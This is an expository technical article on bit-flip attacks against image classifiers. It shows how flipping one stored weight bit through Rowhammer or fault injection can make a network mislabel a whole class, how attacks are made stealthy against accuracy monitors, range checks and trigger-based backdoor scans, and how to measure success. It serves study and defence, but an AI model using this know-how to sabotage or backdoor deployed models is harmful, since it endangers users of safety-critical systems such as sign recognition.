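# How Flipping One Stored Weight Bit Can Make an Image Classifier Mislabel a Whole Class

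## Classifiers, stored weights and flipped bits

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a list of digits, kinds of animal or types of road sign. Most classifiers in use today are neural networks, which compute the label from the pixel values through long chains of multiplication and addition. The numbers they multiply by are called weights. During training, another program adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the network's labels are mostly right. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. To run the classifier, a computer loads the weights into memory, where each one is a short row of bits, and uses the same stored weights for every picture.

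A bit flip turns a stored 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0. Flips occasionally happen by accident in memory hardware, and attackers have learned to cause them deliberately. In a bit-flip attack on a classifier, the attacker changes the weights in memory and doesn't need to take part in training. A flip affects every later image until something overwrites or reloads the weight. It may ruin the whole classifier, install a hidden response to a special pattern, or make the classifier mislabel all or nearly all unaltered images of one class, such as stop signs. The last failure is class-wide misclassification, and the mislabeled class is the source class. Whether a single flip can cause it depends on how much a flip can change a stored number and how much one number affects the choice of label.

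### From image to label

A network works in layers. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard layout, in which each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its own weights and adds a constant, the bias, to each result. Every layer except the last then replaces negative results with zero before passing its output to the next layer. The numbers that enter the last layer are the image's features. Each measures how strongly some visual pattern appears in the image, though no programmer chose the patterns.

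For every class, the last layer holds one weight per feature and usually one bias. It computes

logit of a class = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + … + bias

The logit is the class's score, and the classifier returns the class with the highest one.

A toy classifier has three features and two classes. ResNet-18, a common network of about 11 million weights, has 512 features at this point. In the toy classifier, a picture of a stop sign yields the features 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0. The weights for "stop" are 0.75, 0.2 and −0.1, with a bias of 0.1, so the logit is 1.5 + 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.6. The weights for "speed limit" are 0.25, 0.6 and 0.4 with no bias, so the logit is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.2. The "stop" logit is higher by 0.4. This difference, the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, is the image's margin, and the label is right as long as the margin is positive.

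If the first "stop" weight changes from 0.75 to −0.75, the "stop" logit drops to −1.4 and the classifier labels the picture a speed limit. Because the feature doubles any change in the weight, a drop of more than 0.2 would have been enough to change the label. This effect is easy to calculate because a last-layer weight feeds only one logit. The effect of a weight in an earlier layer is harder to work out by hand, since it can alter many features at once and, through them, every logit.

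### A weight as a 32-bit floating-point number

Full-precision models usually keep each weight in the 32-bit format of the IEEE 754 standard. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give the exponent and 23 bits give the mantissa, the fractional part. The value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + mantissa)

The number 0.75 is 1.5 × 2^−1, so its sign bit is 0, its exponent field holds 126 (01111110 in binary) and its mantissa is 0.5. Li, Meng and colleagues, in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, use this weight to show how unequal the 32 bits are:

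| Bit flipped in 0.75 | Exponent field afterwards | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sign bit | 126 | −0.75 |
| Second-highest mantissa bit | 126 | 0.875 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 127 | 1.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 254 | about 2.5 × 10^38 |

Most weights would grow as drastically as the one in the last row. Any nonzero weight of ordinary size with an absolute value below 2 has a 0 in the highest exponent bit, and trained weights are mostly small fractions. Setting that bit to 1 adds 128 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^128. Six of the eight exponent bits of 0.75 are 1, and flipping any one of them shrinks the weight. The result ranges from 0.1875 down to about 4 × 10^−20, which is effectively zero.

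Weights from 1 up to, but not including, 2 have an exponent field of 127, so flipping its highest bit fills the field with ones. Under the standard, that pattern means infinity for a weight of exactly 1 and "not a number" for the rest. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on language models, incorrectly gives the result for 1.5 as about 3.1 × 10^38. If a class score is "not a number", the label depends on how the software compares such values. Simulations of bit flips should count these cases separately.

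In the stop sign example, eight of the 32 possible flips in the first weight would change the label: the sign bit, the six exponent bits that are 1, and the highest mantissa bit, whose flip takes the weight from 0.75 to 0.5. The flip that produces 2.5 × 10^38 would leave the label correct, because it raises the score of the class the picture already belongs to. (The product overflows to infinity, which is still the highest score.) Whether a flip changes the label therefore depends on the size and direction of the change and on which class's logit the weight contributes to.

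Shorter floating-point formats are also common. *BARE-AI* (2026), a paper on hardware monitors against such attacks, lists FP32, FP16, BF16 and 8-bit integers as the formats a defender should expect, with weights stored in main memory or on-chip memory. BF16 keeps all eight exponent bits, so flipping the highest one has the same effect on 0.75 as in the 32-bit format. FP16 has five exponent bits, and the corresponding flip changes 0.75 to 49,152, which is still far too large for a weight.

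### A weight as an 8-bit integer

A quantized model stores its weights as small integers, usually of 8 bits, and multiplies them by a scale factor to recover approximate real values. This saves memory and often time. Zhang and colleagues mention Tesla's self-driving chip as hardware that keeps all its network weights in 8-bit form. In the usual symmetric scheme the scale, or step size, is the largest absolute weight in the layer divided by 127. (Other schemes also subtract a fixed offset, the zero point, before they multiply.)

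The integers are in two's complement, a way of writing signed numbers in which the top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each flip therefore changes the integer by a known power of two. Flipping the top bit changes it by 128, which makes zero and positive integers negative, and negative ones zero or positive. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an output-layer weight stored as 85 (01010101) becomes −43 (11010101) when its top bit flips.

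If the largest weight in the toy layer is 1.27, the step is 0.01 and the computer stores 0.75 as 75 (01001011). Flipping the top bit changes the weight to −0.53, and flipping the next changes it to 0.11. Either flip mislabels the stop sign. Each of the other six flips either raises the weight or lowers it by at most 0.08, so the label doesn't change. No flip can move the weight by more than 1.28, just over the size of the largest weight in the layer, so jumps to 10^38 are no longer possible. That limit is the main reason researchers regard quantized models as harder to attack. They are still vulnerable, because a shift of 1.28 is more than six times what was needed to mislabel this picture.

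A model described as 8-bit is rarely 8-bit throughout. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) point out that integer-only inference keeps biases as 32-bit integers, while PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, stores the biases of its quantized operators as floating-point numbers. Flipping bit k of a 32-bit integer bias changes it by 2^k steps. These steps are smaller than those of the weights, but flipping either of the top two bits changes the bias by more than a billion steps. Someone checking a deployed model needs the format of every stored array, including biases and normalization constants, not just the format in the product description.

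### Accidents and chosen flips

Neural networks are thought to tolerate small errors, and some evidence supports this for random errors. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work in which a classifier lost no more than 5% accuracy when random errors corrupted 2,600 of its 2.5 million parameters. Such results describe the usual effect of errors, but an attacker looks for the errors that do the most damage, and that damage can be much greater.

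In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan flipped 100 random bits in a quantized 8-bit ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell by less than 1%. When they searched for the most damaging bits instead, flipping 13 of 93 million bits cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level expected from guessing. Random flips are therefore a poor guide to the damage that chosen flips can do. The attack reduced overall accuracy and needed more than one flip, so it does not settle whether a single flip can make a network mislabel one whole class.

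Random tests are even less reassuring for floating-point weights. The same researchers simulated flips of the highest exponent bit in randomly picked 32-bit weights of ResNet-18 and found that a single flip could make the network fail completely. A uniformly random flip in such a weight has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting that bit. A particle strike or a failing memory cell could therefore, in principle, damage the network as an attacker would, but without targeting a particular class.

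### What the attacker needs

Most published attacks assume that the attacker knows the weights (white-box access), has some sample images, and can disturb the memory that holds the model. In *T-BFA*, Rakin, He and colleagues (2020) make the usual assumptions that the attacker has the weights, their gradients (how fast the error changes as each weight changes) and part of the test data, but neither the training data nor the training settings. They also forbid any change to the input images. Attacks that install a hidden response relax this rule, because someone must later show the model an altered image.

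It is often realistic to assume that an attacker knows the weights. Lin and colleagues assume it because many models can be downloaded publicly, and Rakin and colleagues point to side-channel attacks, which recover a model's parameters from physical or timing traces of the computer running it. Partial knowledge may also be enough. Hong and colleagues consider a victim who keeps some layers of a public model and trains the rest. The attacker can then target the layers the two models share. The assumption is harder to meet for a private model trained from scratch. Qiang Zeng, one of the researchers behind the 0.75 example, told SecurityWeek that mounting an effective backdoor attack without knowing the weights remains an open challenge.

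Sample images are much easier to obtain. The 2019 search by Rakin, He and Fan used 128 images for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and 256 for ImageNet. It did not need correct labels because it used the undamaged model's outputs as the reference.

Attackers usually flip bits in memory with Rowhammer, in which a program running on the same machine as the classifier repeatedly accesses rows of memory to disturb cells in neighbouring rows. An attacker with the right access to the hardware can instead use lasers, electromagnetic pulses or voltage glitches. Hong and colleagues distinguish a "surgical" attacker, who can flip a bit at an intended place, from a "blind" one, who cannot tell where in the model a flip will land. They note that knowing the weights gives a blind attacker no significant advantage. A surgical attacker can plan to make the classifier mislabel one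 class without affecting the others, but a blind attacker could do so only by chance.

Abumandour and colleagues identify three assumptions behind most earlier attacks: that the parameters are known, that every chosen bit flips, and that the parameters stay the same between the search and the attack. The last assumption fails if the operator keeps training the model on new data, which makes the list of chosen bits out of date. Their attack avoids all three by accepting any flip in the small high-precision arrays. However, it is designed to reduce the whole model to chance accuracy and offers no way to pick a class. It therefore weakens the case for relying on secret weights to prevent sabotage in general, but leaves open how much secrecy helps protect a chosen class.

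### How the research developed

This line of work began when Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Fault injection attack on deep neural network*, changed a classifier's output by altering a single bias. Two studies in 2019 examined individual bits. Hong and colleagues flipped bits one at a time across 19 networks and measured the loss of overall accuracy, while Rakin, He and Fan developed a search for small sets of damaging bits in quantized models. The 2020 *T-BFA* paper adapted that search to target classes, aiming to make the classifier assign images of a source class to a target class of the attacker's choice. Dong, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *One-bit Flip is All You Need*, reduced the number of flips by letting the attacker take part in training the model, though Li and colleagues note that this method mislabels one specific image and does not extend to others. One-bit backdoors followed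 in 2025. In these attacks, a single flip makes the classifier respond to a trigger, a pattern added to the image, and otherwise leaves it working almost as before. OneFlip, a method by Li and colleagues, does this for full-precision models, and *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li and colleagues, 2025) does it for quantized ones. Roy and Wang (2026), in *ROBBIN*, first measured which bits can be flipped in a given memory chip, then built the backdoor around those bits.

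## Deciding what counts as losing a class and what counts as stealth

A classifier can lose a class in two ways. One is suppression, in which images of the source class get any label but the right one. A flip that lowers the "stop" logit has this effect: each stop sign takes the label of whichever class came second, so some become speed limits and others yield signs. The other is redirection, in which the source images all get the same target label, for example because a flip has raised the "speed limit" logit on every stop sign. A redirected class is always suppressed as well, but a suppressed class may scatter over a dozen labels. (The toy classifier has only two classes, so there the two failures coincide.)

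An attacker needs only suppression to make a car drive through a junction, but needs redirection to the right target to make it speed up. A defender should test for both, because a classifier can stop recognizing a class entirely and still score near zero on a test for redirection to one target.

### Measuring the failure

The simplest measure is per-class accuracy, the share of a class's images that get the right label. Suppression is complete when the source class's accuracy is zero. Hong and colleagues recorded per-class accuracy alongside overall accuracy to see whether a flip made a few classes dominate the rest. Measuring redirection also requires the share of source-class images that get the target label.

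Rakin and colleagues call that second figure the attack success rate and compute it on unaltered images of the source class. Li and colleagues use the same name for the share of test images classified as the target class after someone has added a trigger to them, so a rate of 99.9% in their sense doesn't measure how the model classifies an ordinary stop sign. One of Rakin and colleagues' attacks sends every class to a single target, and its success rate covers the whole test set, including images that already belonged to the target class. With ten equal classes, a perfect undamaged classifier would already score 10%. An ordinary classifier also mistakes a few hens for geese before any bit is flipped, so a paper should report the rate before the flip alongside the rate after it.

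Benign accuracy, the accuracy on ordinary images after the flip, is also ambiguous, because it can include or leave out the source class. If a flip reduces accuracy to zero on one of ten equally sized classes and leaves the other nine at 95%, benign accuracy is 85.5% with the source class and 95% without it. Rakin and colleagues leave out the source class on CIFAR-10 but use all 50,000 test images on ImageNet, where the source class has only 50 images and hardly affects the result.

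An attack can damage one of the other classes without lowering its accuracy. If stop signs and speed limit signs are equally common and the classifier labels every stop sign "speed limit", every true speed limit sign can still get the right label. The per-class accuracy for speed limit signs is then unchanged, but the "speed limit" label is unreliable because about half of the images that receive it are stop signs.

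The last common measure is the relative accuracy drop, which Hong and colleagues define as

relative accuracy drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

They apply it to the overall accuracy of a model and count a flip as damaging when the drop exceeds 0.1.

### What one lost class does to overall accuracy

Losing a class lowers overall accuracy by the class's share of the images times its previous accuracy. The table shows the result for equally common classes that all start at 95% accuracy, when a flip reduces one class to zero and does not change the others.

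| Number of classes | Overall accuracy afterwards | Loss in percentage points | Relative accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85.5% | 9.5 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 90.25% | 4.75 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 94.05% | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 94.905% | 0.095 | 0.001 |

With 1,000 equally common classes, the loss in overall accuracy cannot exceed 0.1 points, even if the source class started at 100%. Class frequency matters as much as the number of classes. If stop signs make up 1% of what a camera sees, mislabeling all of them lowers overall accuracy by at most one point, however few classes there are. The actual drop can also be smaller than the table suggests, because the model stops assigning images from other classes to the suppressed class, and some of those images then get their correct labels.

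The same arithmetic can also reveal damage to other classes. When Rakin and colleagues made a ResNet-18 classify hens as geese, using the attack variant meant to spare other classes, ImageNet accuracy fell from about 69% to about 59%. Hens account for at most 0.1 points of that drop, so nearly all of it came from the other classes.

If all classes are equally common and equally accurate, the relative drop in overall accuracy from losing one is one divided by the number of classes. Hong and colleagues count a flip as damaging only if the relative drop is more than 0.1. A flip that erases one of ten such classes and does nothing else causes a drop of exactly 0.10, so their count could omit it on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a flip would have to do damage equal to losing more than 100 classes before it counted.

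Hong and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which a flip had to mislabel one chosen image while keeping the relative drop in accuracy under 0.05. On the ten-class problems they used, a flip could stay under that limit while mislabeling almost half of a class, but not a whole class. With more than 20 equal classes, a flip could mislabel a whole class and still stay under the limit.

Li and colleagues set a tighter limit for their one-bit backdoor, allowing accuracy to fall by at most 0.1 points on 1,024 clean images. One net new error is 0.098 points and two are 0.195, so the limit allows one. On CIFAR-10, a random sample of that size holds about 100 images per class, so losing a class would clearly exceed the limit. On ImageNet, it holds about one image per class, so losing a class would often stay within the limit. Their full ImageNet test is more reassuring, because the average loss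 was 0.003 points, or about 1.5 images in 50,000, and losing a typical class would have added about 40 errors. A low average could still include a bad case, which only per-class results would rule out.

Li and co-authors report an average accuracy loss of 0.0% for their backdoor in quantized models. If that figure is rounded, the loss could be just under 0.05 percentage points. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, that would be almost 25 errors, or about half the images in one class.

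### How many images stand behind the word "all"

A test on a finite set of images can't show that a classifier mislabels every image of a class. It can limit how many images still get the right label. Suppose that a share p of the class survives the flip. The chance of seeing no survivors among n randomly chosen images is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

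because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the surviving share. With no correct labels among 50 images, up to about 6% of the class may still survive. With none among 1,000, the bound falls to 0.3%. A single survivor among 1,000 raises it to nearly 0.5%.

Rakin and colleagues report that their attack makes the classifier label all hens as geese. ImageNet has 50 test images of hens; they used 25 to find the bits and the other 25 to measure success. Even with no failures among 25 images, up to about 11% of hens could still avoid being labeled as geese. On CIFAR-10 they measured success on 500 held-out images per source class, which lowers that limit to 0.6%. But when they compare methods, they list 1,000 images for their own CIFAR-10 result. The class has only 1,000 test images, so either the number is a mistake or it includes the images used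 to find the bits.

In the same comparison, Liu and colleagues' 2017 attacks have perfect scores on 100 images, which gives a bound of 3%. An earlier method, the fault sneaking attack, was tested on only 16, which gives a bound of 17%. Per-class figures from a broad survey can be weaker still. To save time, Hong and colleagues tested each flip on a random tenth of the validation images in every class, which on ImageNet means five images. Even if all five were misclassified, up to 45% of the class could still be classified correctly. Their sample was large enough to estimate overall accuracy, but too small to show that an ImageNet class had been lost.

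The bound also assumes that nobody used the test images to choose the flip. In *SBFA*, a study of single flips in language models, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) ranked candidate flips, tried 100 of them on the same 100 examples, and kept the most damaging one. If each candidate really left 3% of answers correct, about five of the 100 would score zero by luck. Someone who screens thousands of flips this way should retest the most damaging ones on new images before calling any of them class-wide.

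Testing on new images from the same collection shows only how the flip affects images of that kind. If a flip makes the classifier mislabel every daytime stop sign in a test set, the classifier may still label some stop signs correctly at night or in snow, and testing more daytime photographs would not reveal this.

### Stealth, and who fails to notice

Researchers use "stealthy" for several properties, each of which hides the attack from a different observer. High accuracy on the other classes hides it from an operator who watches only overall accuracy and from most users, who never encounter an image of the source class. An operator who monitors results by class can still detect it.

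Needing only a few flips mainly makes an attack feasible, because an attacker can flip only a small fraction of memory cells. It adds limited stealth. A checksum, a short number computed from all the weights' bits, will normally change whether one bit flips or a hundred. Fewer flips are harder to detect when someone compares only a sample of weights with a clean copy. Checking a random 1% of the weights finds a single changed weight 1% of the time, but finds at least one of 100 changed weights 63% of the time.

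According to Roy and Wang, Rowhammer can also flip bits that the attacker did not choose, and these collateral flips reduce both the attack's success and ordinary accuracy. An attack designed around one flip is therefore as stealthy as planned only if no other bits flip.

Stealth can also depend on when the model is changed. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) calls its attack stealthy because Rowhammer alters the model only while it is running in memory. An engineer who tested the model before deployment, or who inspects the file on disk, will find nothing wrong with it.

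Someone may also look at the weights themselves without having a clean copy for comparison. A weight near 10^38 stands out in any summary of a layer. Guo and colleagues therefore accept a flip only if

lowest weight in the layer ≤ flipped weight ≤ highest weight in the layer

where both limits come from the undamaged model. In their example, a layer's weights run from −1 to 1 and one of them is 0.5, stored in 16-bit floating point. Flipping the highest exponent bit gives 32,768 and breaks the condition. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit gives about 0.5005, which satisfies it but changes almost nothing. Flipping the sign gives −0.5, the largest change that stays in range.

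Guo and colleagues devised this condition for language models, but it applies directly to image classifiers. The toy classifier's last layer has six weights, from −0.1 to 0.75. Of the eight flips in the 0.75 weight that mislabel the stop sign, only the sign flip falls outside that range. The other seven shrink the weight to between 0 and 0.5, so a range check, though good at finding enormous weights, would miss all of them. Storing weights as 8-bit integers doesn't guarantee that a flip stays in range, because flipping the top bit would change 0.75 to −0.53, which is below this layer's lowest weight.

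Published attacks do not all meet this standard, and an attack that is stealthy under one test may not be under another. Li and colleagues' flip can pass a test of benign accuracy but fail a range check, because they deliberately raise a last-layer weight above 1, well above the other weights on the same feature.

Keeping weights in range usually prevents numerical errors as well. A huge weight can produce infinity or "not a number", and the software may then stop or log an error, which alerts whoever runs the system and can also end the attack early. When Guo and colleagues tried an older search method on a language model with 32-bit weights, a numerical error stopped it after four flips, with accuracy still at 73%. With the range condition added, the same method ran for 13 flips and took accuracy to 1%. Their own method needed one flip to reach zero. These results measure overall accuracy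 on a language task, not accuracy on a single image class, but they show that the condition helps the attacker as well as hiding the attack.

A person who sees the labels may also notice the attack. They may take a stop sign labeled as another road sign for an ordinary mistake, but not one labeled as a giraffe. Suppression often produces plausible errors with no extra effort, because the second-highest logit tends to belong to a similar-looking class. Redirection lets the attacker choose the label, but the source images then all get that same label, which looks odd to anyone who sees many of them. Hen and goose are a plausible pair, but Rakin and colleagues picked them at random, so their result doesn't show that an attacker can get a plausible label whenever one is needed.

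Some wrong labels seem easier to cause than others. In Hong and colleagues' test on single images, a one-bit flip in any one of about 8,000 parameters of a CIFAR-10 network could make it label a chosen frog as a cat, but only about 3,000 parameters could make it label a chosen cat as a frog. If whole classes behave similarly, an attacker who wants a particular wrong label will have fewer bits to choose from.

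### Two uses of the word "backdoor"

Researchers disagree about whether an attack without a trigger can be a backdoor. Li and colleagues define a backdoored model as one that still labels ordinary images correctly and misclassifies only images that carry the trigger. They classify single-flip attacks that cause errors on ordinary images as "fault injection". Dong and colleagues also reserve "backdoor" for attacks with triggers. They divide bit-flip attacks by goal into those that reduce accuracy to guessing, those that install a trigger and those that change the output for specific ordinary images. Class-wide misclassification doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, because it affects far more than a few specific images but leaves most of the model's accuracy intact.

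*Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) uses "backdoor" more broadly, to include attacks without a trigger. Its backdoors make a face-recognition model fail on natural photographs of people the attacker has chosen, and the attacker has no control over how those people look. By this usage, a bit flip that makes a classifier mislabel every ordinary stop sign while it handles other signs normally installs a backdoor, and the class itself takes the place of a trigger.

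Whether an attack uses a trigger affects which defences apply. Many backdoor detectors try to reconstruct the trigger, remove it from incoming images or filter out images that contain it. Zehavi and colleagues argue that such methods are unlikely to work when there is no trigger. A classifier that has passed a backdoor scan may therefore still have lost a class, and readers can't properly judge a paper's claim that its attack resists backdoor defences until they know whether those defences depend on finding a trigger.

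## How one changed weight can affect every image of a class

Flipping a bit in a weight affects each image differently, so the classifier mislabels a whole class only if the effect is large enough on every image in it. For the last layer, a short derivation gives the exact condition. It relies on arithmetic, not experiments, and the road-sign numbers that illustrate it are invented.

### The condition for losing a class

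Write h(j) for the value of feature j on an image, and w(k,j) for the last-layer weight that multiplies this feature in the logit of class k. If a flip changes w(k,j) by an amount d, then

new logit k = old logit k + d × h(j)

and all the other logits stay the same.

Suppose the weight feeds the source class's own logit, d is negative and the feature is positive. The image's margin then shrinks by −d × h(j), and the classifier mislabels the image if

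−d × h(j) > margin

or, after dividing by the feature, if −d is larger than margin / h(j). To suppress the whole class, −d has to exceed the largest value of this ratio among the class's images.

The image with the largest ratio isn't always the one with the largest margin. A clean stop sign in daylight might have a margin of 6 and a feature of 1.5, for a ratio of 4. A faded one might have a margin of 2 and a feature of 0.2, for a ratio of 10. Lowering the weight by 5 would mislabel the clean sign but not the faded one. Someone who records the features and logits of a set of images can calculate how every last-layer flip would affect those images without running the damaged model.

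Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, define the margin in the same way and ask how small a weight change can alter a label. For the toy stop sign from the first section, changing the label through the first "stop" weight alone required lowering it by more than 0.2. Their bound allows all six last-layer weights to change at once, which reduces the smallest total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, to about 0.12. Such guarantees rule out label changes from small disturbances, such as rounding, but give little protection against an attacker who can make a single enormous change.

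### Why suppression spares other classes

A correctly labeled yield sign has "yield" as its highest logit. Lowering the "stop" logit leaves "yield" the highest, so the label stays right. Likewise, lowering the source class's logit can't cause an error on any correctly labeled image outside that class.

Raising a target logit is different. The target class takes over an image of another class when

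d × h(j) > highest logit − target logit

and this applies to the source images and to everyone else's. Call the right-hand side the gap. To move the whole source class and nothing else, d has to satisfy

largest gap / h(j) on source images < d < smallest gap / h(j) on images of other classes

where the "other classes" leave out the target class, whose own images only become safer. Such a d exists only if the feature is active on the source class and quiet elsewhere, relative to the gaps. Redirection thus depends on the whole data set, while suppression depends only on the source images.

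Evans and Tanner also pose a class-level version of the problem, in which every image of one class must get a wrong label while the outputs for all other images stay exactly the same. Changing one last-layer weight could achieve this only if the weight's feature were zero on every image outside the class. An attacker can accept some change in those other outputs, because logits can change a lot without changing a label.

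Suppressing a class's logit sometimes also redirects its images to a single other class. If "speed limit" has the second-highest logit on every stop sign, lowering the "stop" logit below it makes the classifier label them all "speed limit", without causing errors on other classes. The attacker can't choose the target class in that case.

This assumes that features are zero or positive, as they are after ReLU, the usual step that replaces negative results with zero. Some networks, including most vision transformers, pass negative values to the last layer. In those networks, lowering a weight raises the logit for any image where the feature it multiplies is negative, so the network can give the source label to images of other classes.

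### A floating-point flip that removes a class

A last-layer weight of −0.05 in 32-bit floating point has an exponent field of 122, or 01111010 in binary. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes the field to 250 and multiplies the weight by 2^128, which gives about −1.7 × 10^37. An image of the class with a margin of 6 is then mislabeled if the feature this weight multiplies is larger than about 3.5 × 10^−37. In practice, this means that every image of the class with a positive value for that feature is mislabeled.

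The table compares this flip with the same flip in a weight of +0.05 that feeds the "speed limit" logit. It lists the logits in the order stop, speed limit, yield. The two flips are made separately, and all the starting values are invented.

| Image | Feature | Logits before | After −0.05 flips in the "stop" logit | After 0.05 flips in the "speed limit" logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.5 | 9, 3, 1 | −2.6 × 10^37, 3, 1: speed limit | 9, 2.6 × 10^37, 1: speed limit |
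| Speed limit sign | 0.4 | 2, 8, 1 | −6.8 × 10^36, 8, 1: speed limit | 2, 6.8 × 10^36, 1: speed limit |
| Yield sign | 0.2 | 1, 2, 7 | −3.4 × 10^36, 2, 7: yield | 1, 3.4 × 10^36, 7: speed limit |

Both flips make the classifier label the stop sign as a speed limit sign. The first causes no other errors, but the second also makes it mislabel the yield sign, even though the feature is weak there. When a positive weight becomes enormous, the classifier assigns that weight's class to every image in which its feature isn't zero. In a classifier with a thousand classes, this could ruin accuracy on nearly all of them.

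A smaller rise in the "speed limit" weight would mislabel the stop sign but not the yield sign. The stop sign's gap is 6 and its feature is 1.5, so the weight has to rise by more than 4 to mislabel it. The yield sign's gap is 5 and its feature is 0.2, so it stays correct until the rise exceeds 25. But one flip can't raise the weight from 0.05 by an amount between 4 and 25. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), which calculates the expected error from random flips in several number formats, gives the rule that flipping exponent bit j multiplies or divides the weight by 2^(2^j), counting j from zero at the lowest bit. For 0.05, flipping one of the three exponent bits that are 0 raises the weight to 0.1, 0.8 or 1.7 × 10^37.

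Li and colleagues found the same obstacle when designing their one-bit backdoor. Flipping one bit of a weight between −1 and 1 produces a value that is either below 2 in magnitude or enormous. They also set each last-layer weight of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 in turn to values from 1 to 40, and many could be set as high as 30 with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images. That suggests those weights multiply features that are weak on ordinary images, or features that already favor the right class. An attacker who wants to redirect unaltered images needs a weight whose feature is strong on the source class.

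Weights of 2 or more are an exception, because their highest exponent bit is already 1. One flip can turn 2.5 into 5, 10, 40 or 640. Such weights are unusual in a trained last layer, but they are worth checking separately because a flip can move them into the range where clean redirection is possible.

Li and colleagues reject the highest exponent bit for their backdoor because the resulting weight would reduce accuracy too much. They consider only positive weights, for which the table shows the same problem. But if the weight is negative and its feature is never negative, the flip can cause new errors on images of at most one class, which barely affects overall accuracy on ImageNet.

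Published one-bit tests by Hong and colleagues give some indirect support for this. In the last layer of LeNet-5, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, they found negative parameters for which one flip caused a relative accuracy drop of more than 10%. In the sign and exponent bits, only flips from 0 to 1 had such an effect, and these make a negative parameter more negative. Since LeNet-5's last layer receives only zero or positive features, such a flip can only lower one digit's logit, so all the lost correct answers must be for images of that digit. The network originally classified 98.81% of 10,000 test images correctly, so a relative drop of more than 10% means that it lost more than 988 correct answers. The most common digit in the test set, 1, has 1,135 images, so a single flip must have caused at least 87% of one digit's images to be mislabeled.

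That figure follows from Hong and colleagues' accuracy threshold and the arithmetic, though they don't report it themselves. It holds if the flips left the logits as ordinary numbers or infinities, and it covers only suppression, on a small network with ten classes.

### Zeros, infinities and undefined values

The flip doesn't change an image's label if the feature that the weight multiplies is exactly zero for that image, because even a weight of −1.7 × 10^37 then adds nothing to the logit. Exact zeros are common after ReLU. They are less common in networks such as ResNet-18, which averages each feature over a grid of positions (7 by 7 for a standard ImageNet picture) just before the last layer, because the average is zero only if the feature is zero at every position. A handful of images on which the feature is zero may determine whether changing the weight can remove a class completely.

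Suppression still works when the feature is very large. The largest finite 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10^38, so a feature above 20 takes the product to minus infinity, which is still lower than any ordinary logit. Plus infinity is less predictable. It is the highest value if the software compares logits directly, but software that first converts logits to probabilities usually subtracts the highest logit from all of them. Infinity minus infinity is undefined, so the probabilities can all become "not a number".

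The exceptions from the first section apply to negative weights too. A weight of exactly −1 becomes minus infinity, which gives an undefined result when multiplied by a zero feature. A weight between −1 and −2 becomes "not a number", and so does its class's logit on every image, whatever the feature's value. The effect on the labels then depends on how the system finds the highest logit. A simple loop that uses a greater-than test will skip the undefined logit, so the classifier will stop using that label, unless that logit comes first in the list. PyTorch's standard function for finding the highest value treats "not a number" as the highest, so every image would get that label.

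Averages over random flips can hide these cases. *From Arithmetic to Logic* excludes infinities and undefined values when calculating expected error, so its averages cover only flips that produce finite numbers.

In FP16, the flip changes −0.05 to only about −3,277. An image with a margin of 6 then keeps its label if its feature is below about 0.0018, so some weakly activated images could keep labels that they would lose in a 32-bit model.

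### An 8-bit flip that falls short

Suppose a quantized model stores a last-layer weight as the integer 20 (00010100) with a scale of 0.005, so the weight is 0.10. Flipping the top bit changes the integer to −108 and the weight to −0.54, a drop of 0.64. If the feature this weight multiplies has a value of 1.5 for an image of a stop sign, the stop-sign logit falls by 0.96. That reduces a margin of 6 over the next class to 5.04, so the label doesn't change.

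This flip would mislabel the picture only if the feature were larger than about 9.4. Flipping any other single bit changes the weight by less. Flipping several bits of the same weight adds little, because going from 20 to −128, the lowest integer that 8 bits can hold, takes three flips and lowers the weight by only 0.74.

Flipping the top bits of several different weights works better. If seven "stop" weights each multiply a feature of about 1.5 and each flip lowers its weight by 0.64, the "stop" logit falls by 6.72 and the stop sign gets a wrong label. The attacker could also use some of those flips to raise the "speed limit" logit, since either change narrows the difference between the two logits.

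*Targeted Attack Against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack built on this principle. The attack changes only the last-layer weights of the source and target classes. Its search penalizes a source logit that is too high or a target logit that is too low, and separately penalizes errors on other images. On an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the attack needed 7.37 flips on average to redirect one chosen image, and accuracy on the rest fell by 0.09 percentage points. The match with the seven flips in the illustration is a coincidence, but one would expect a number of that order when each flip can make only a limited change.

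Making a model mislabel a whole class is usually harder than making it mislabel one image, because the same flips have to work on every image in the class, including those where the useful features are weak. This is consistent with the 27 flips Rakin and colleagues used to make a model label hens as geese. An attacker who only wants to ruin overall accuracy doesn't need the flips to work on every image of a class, but Rakin and colleagues' 2019 attack of this kind still needed a median of 17 flips for an 8-bit AlexNet, an older image classifier.

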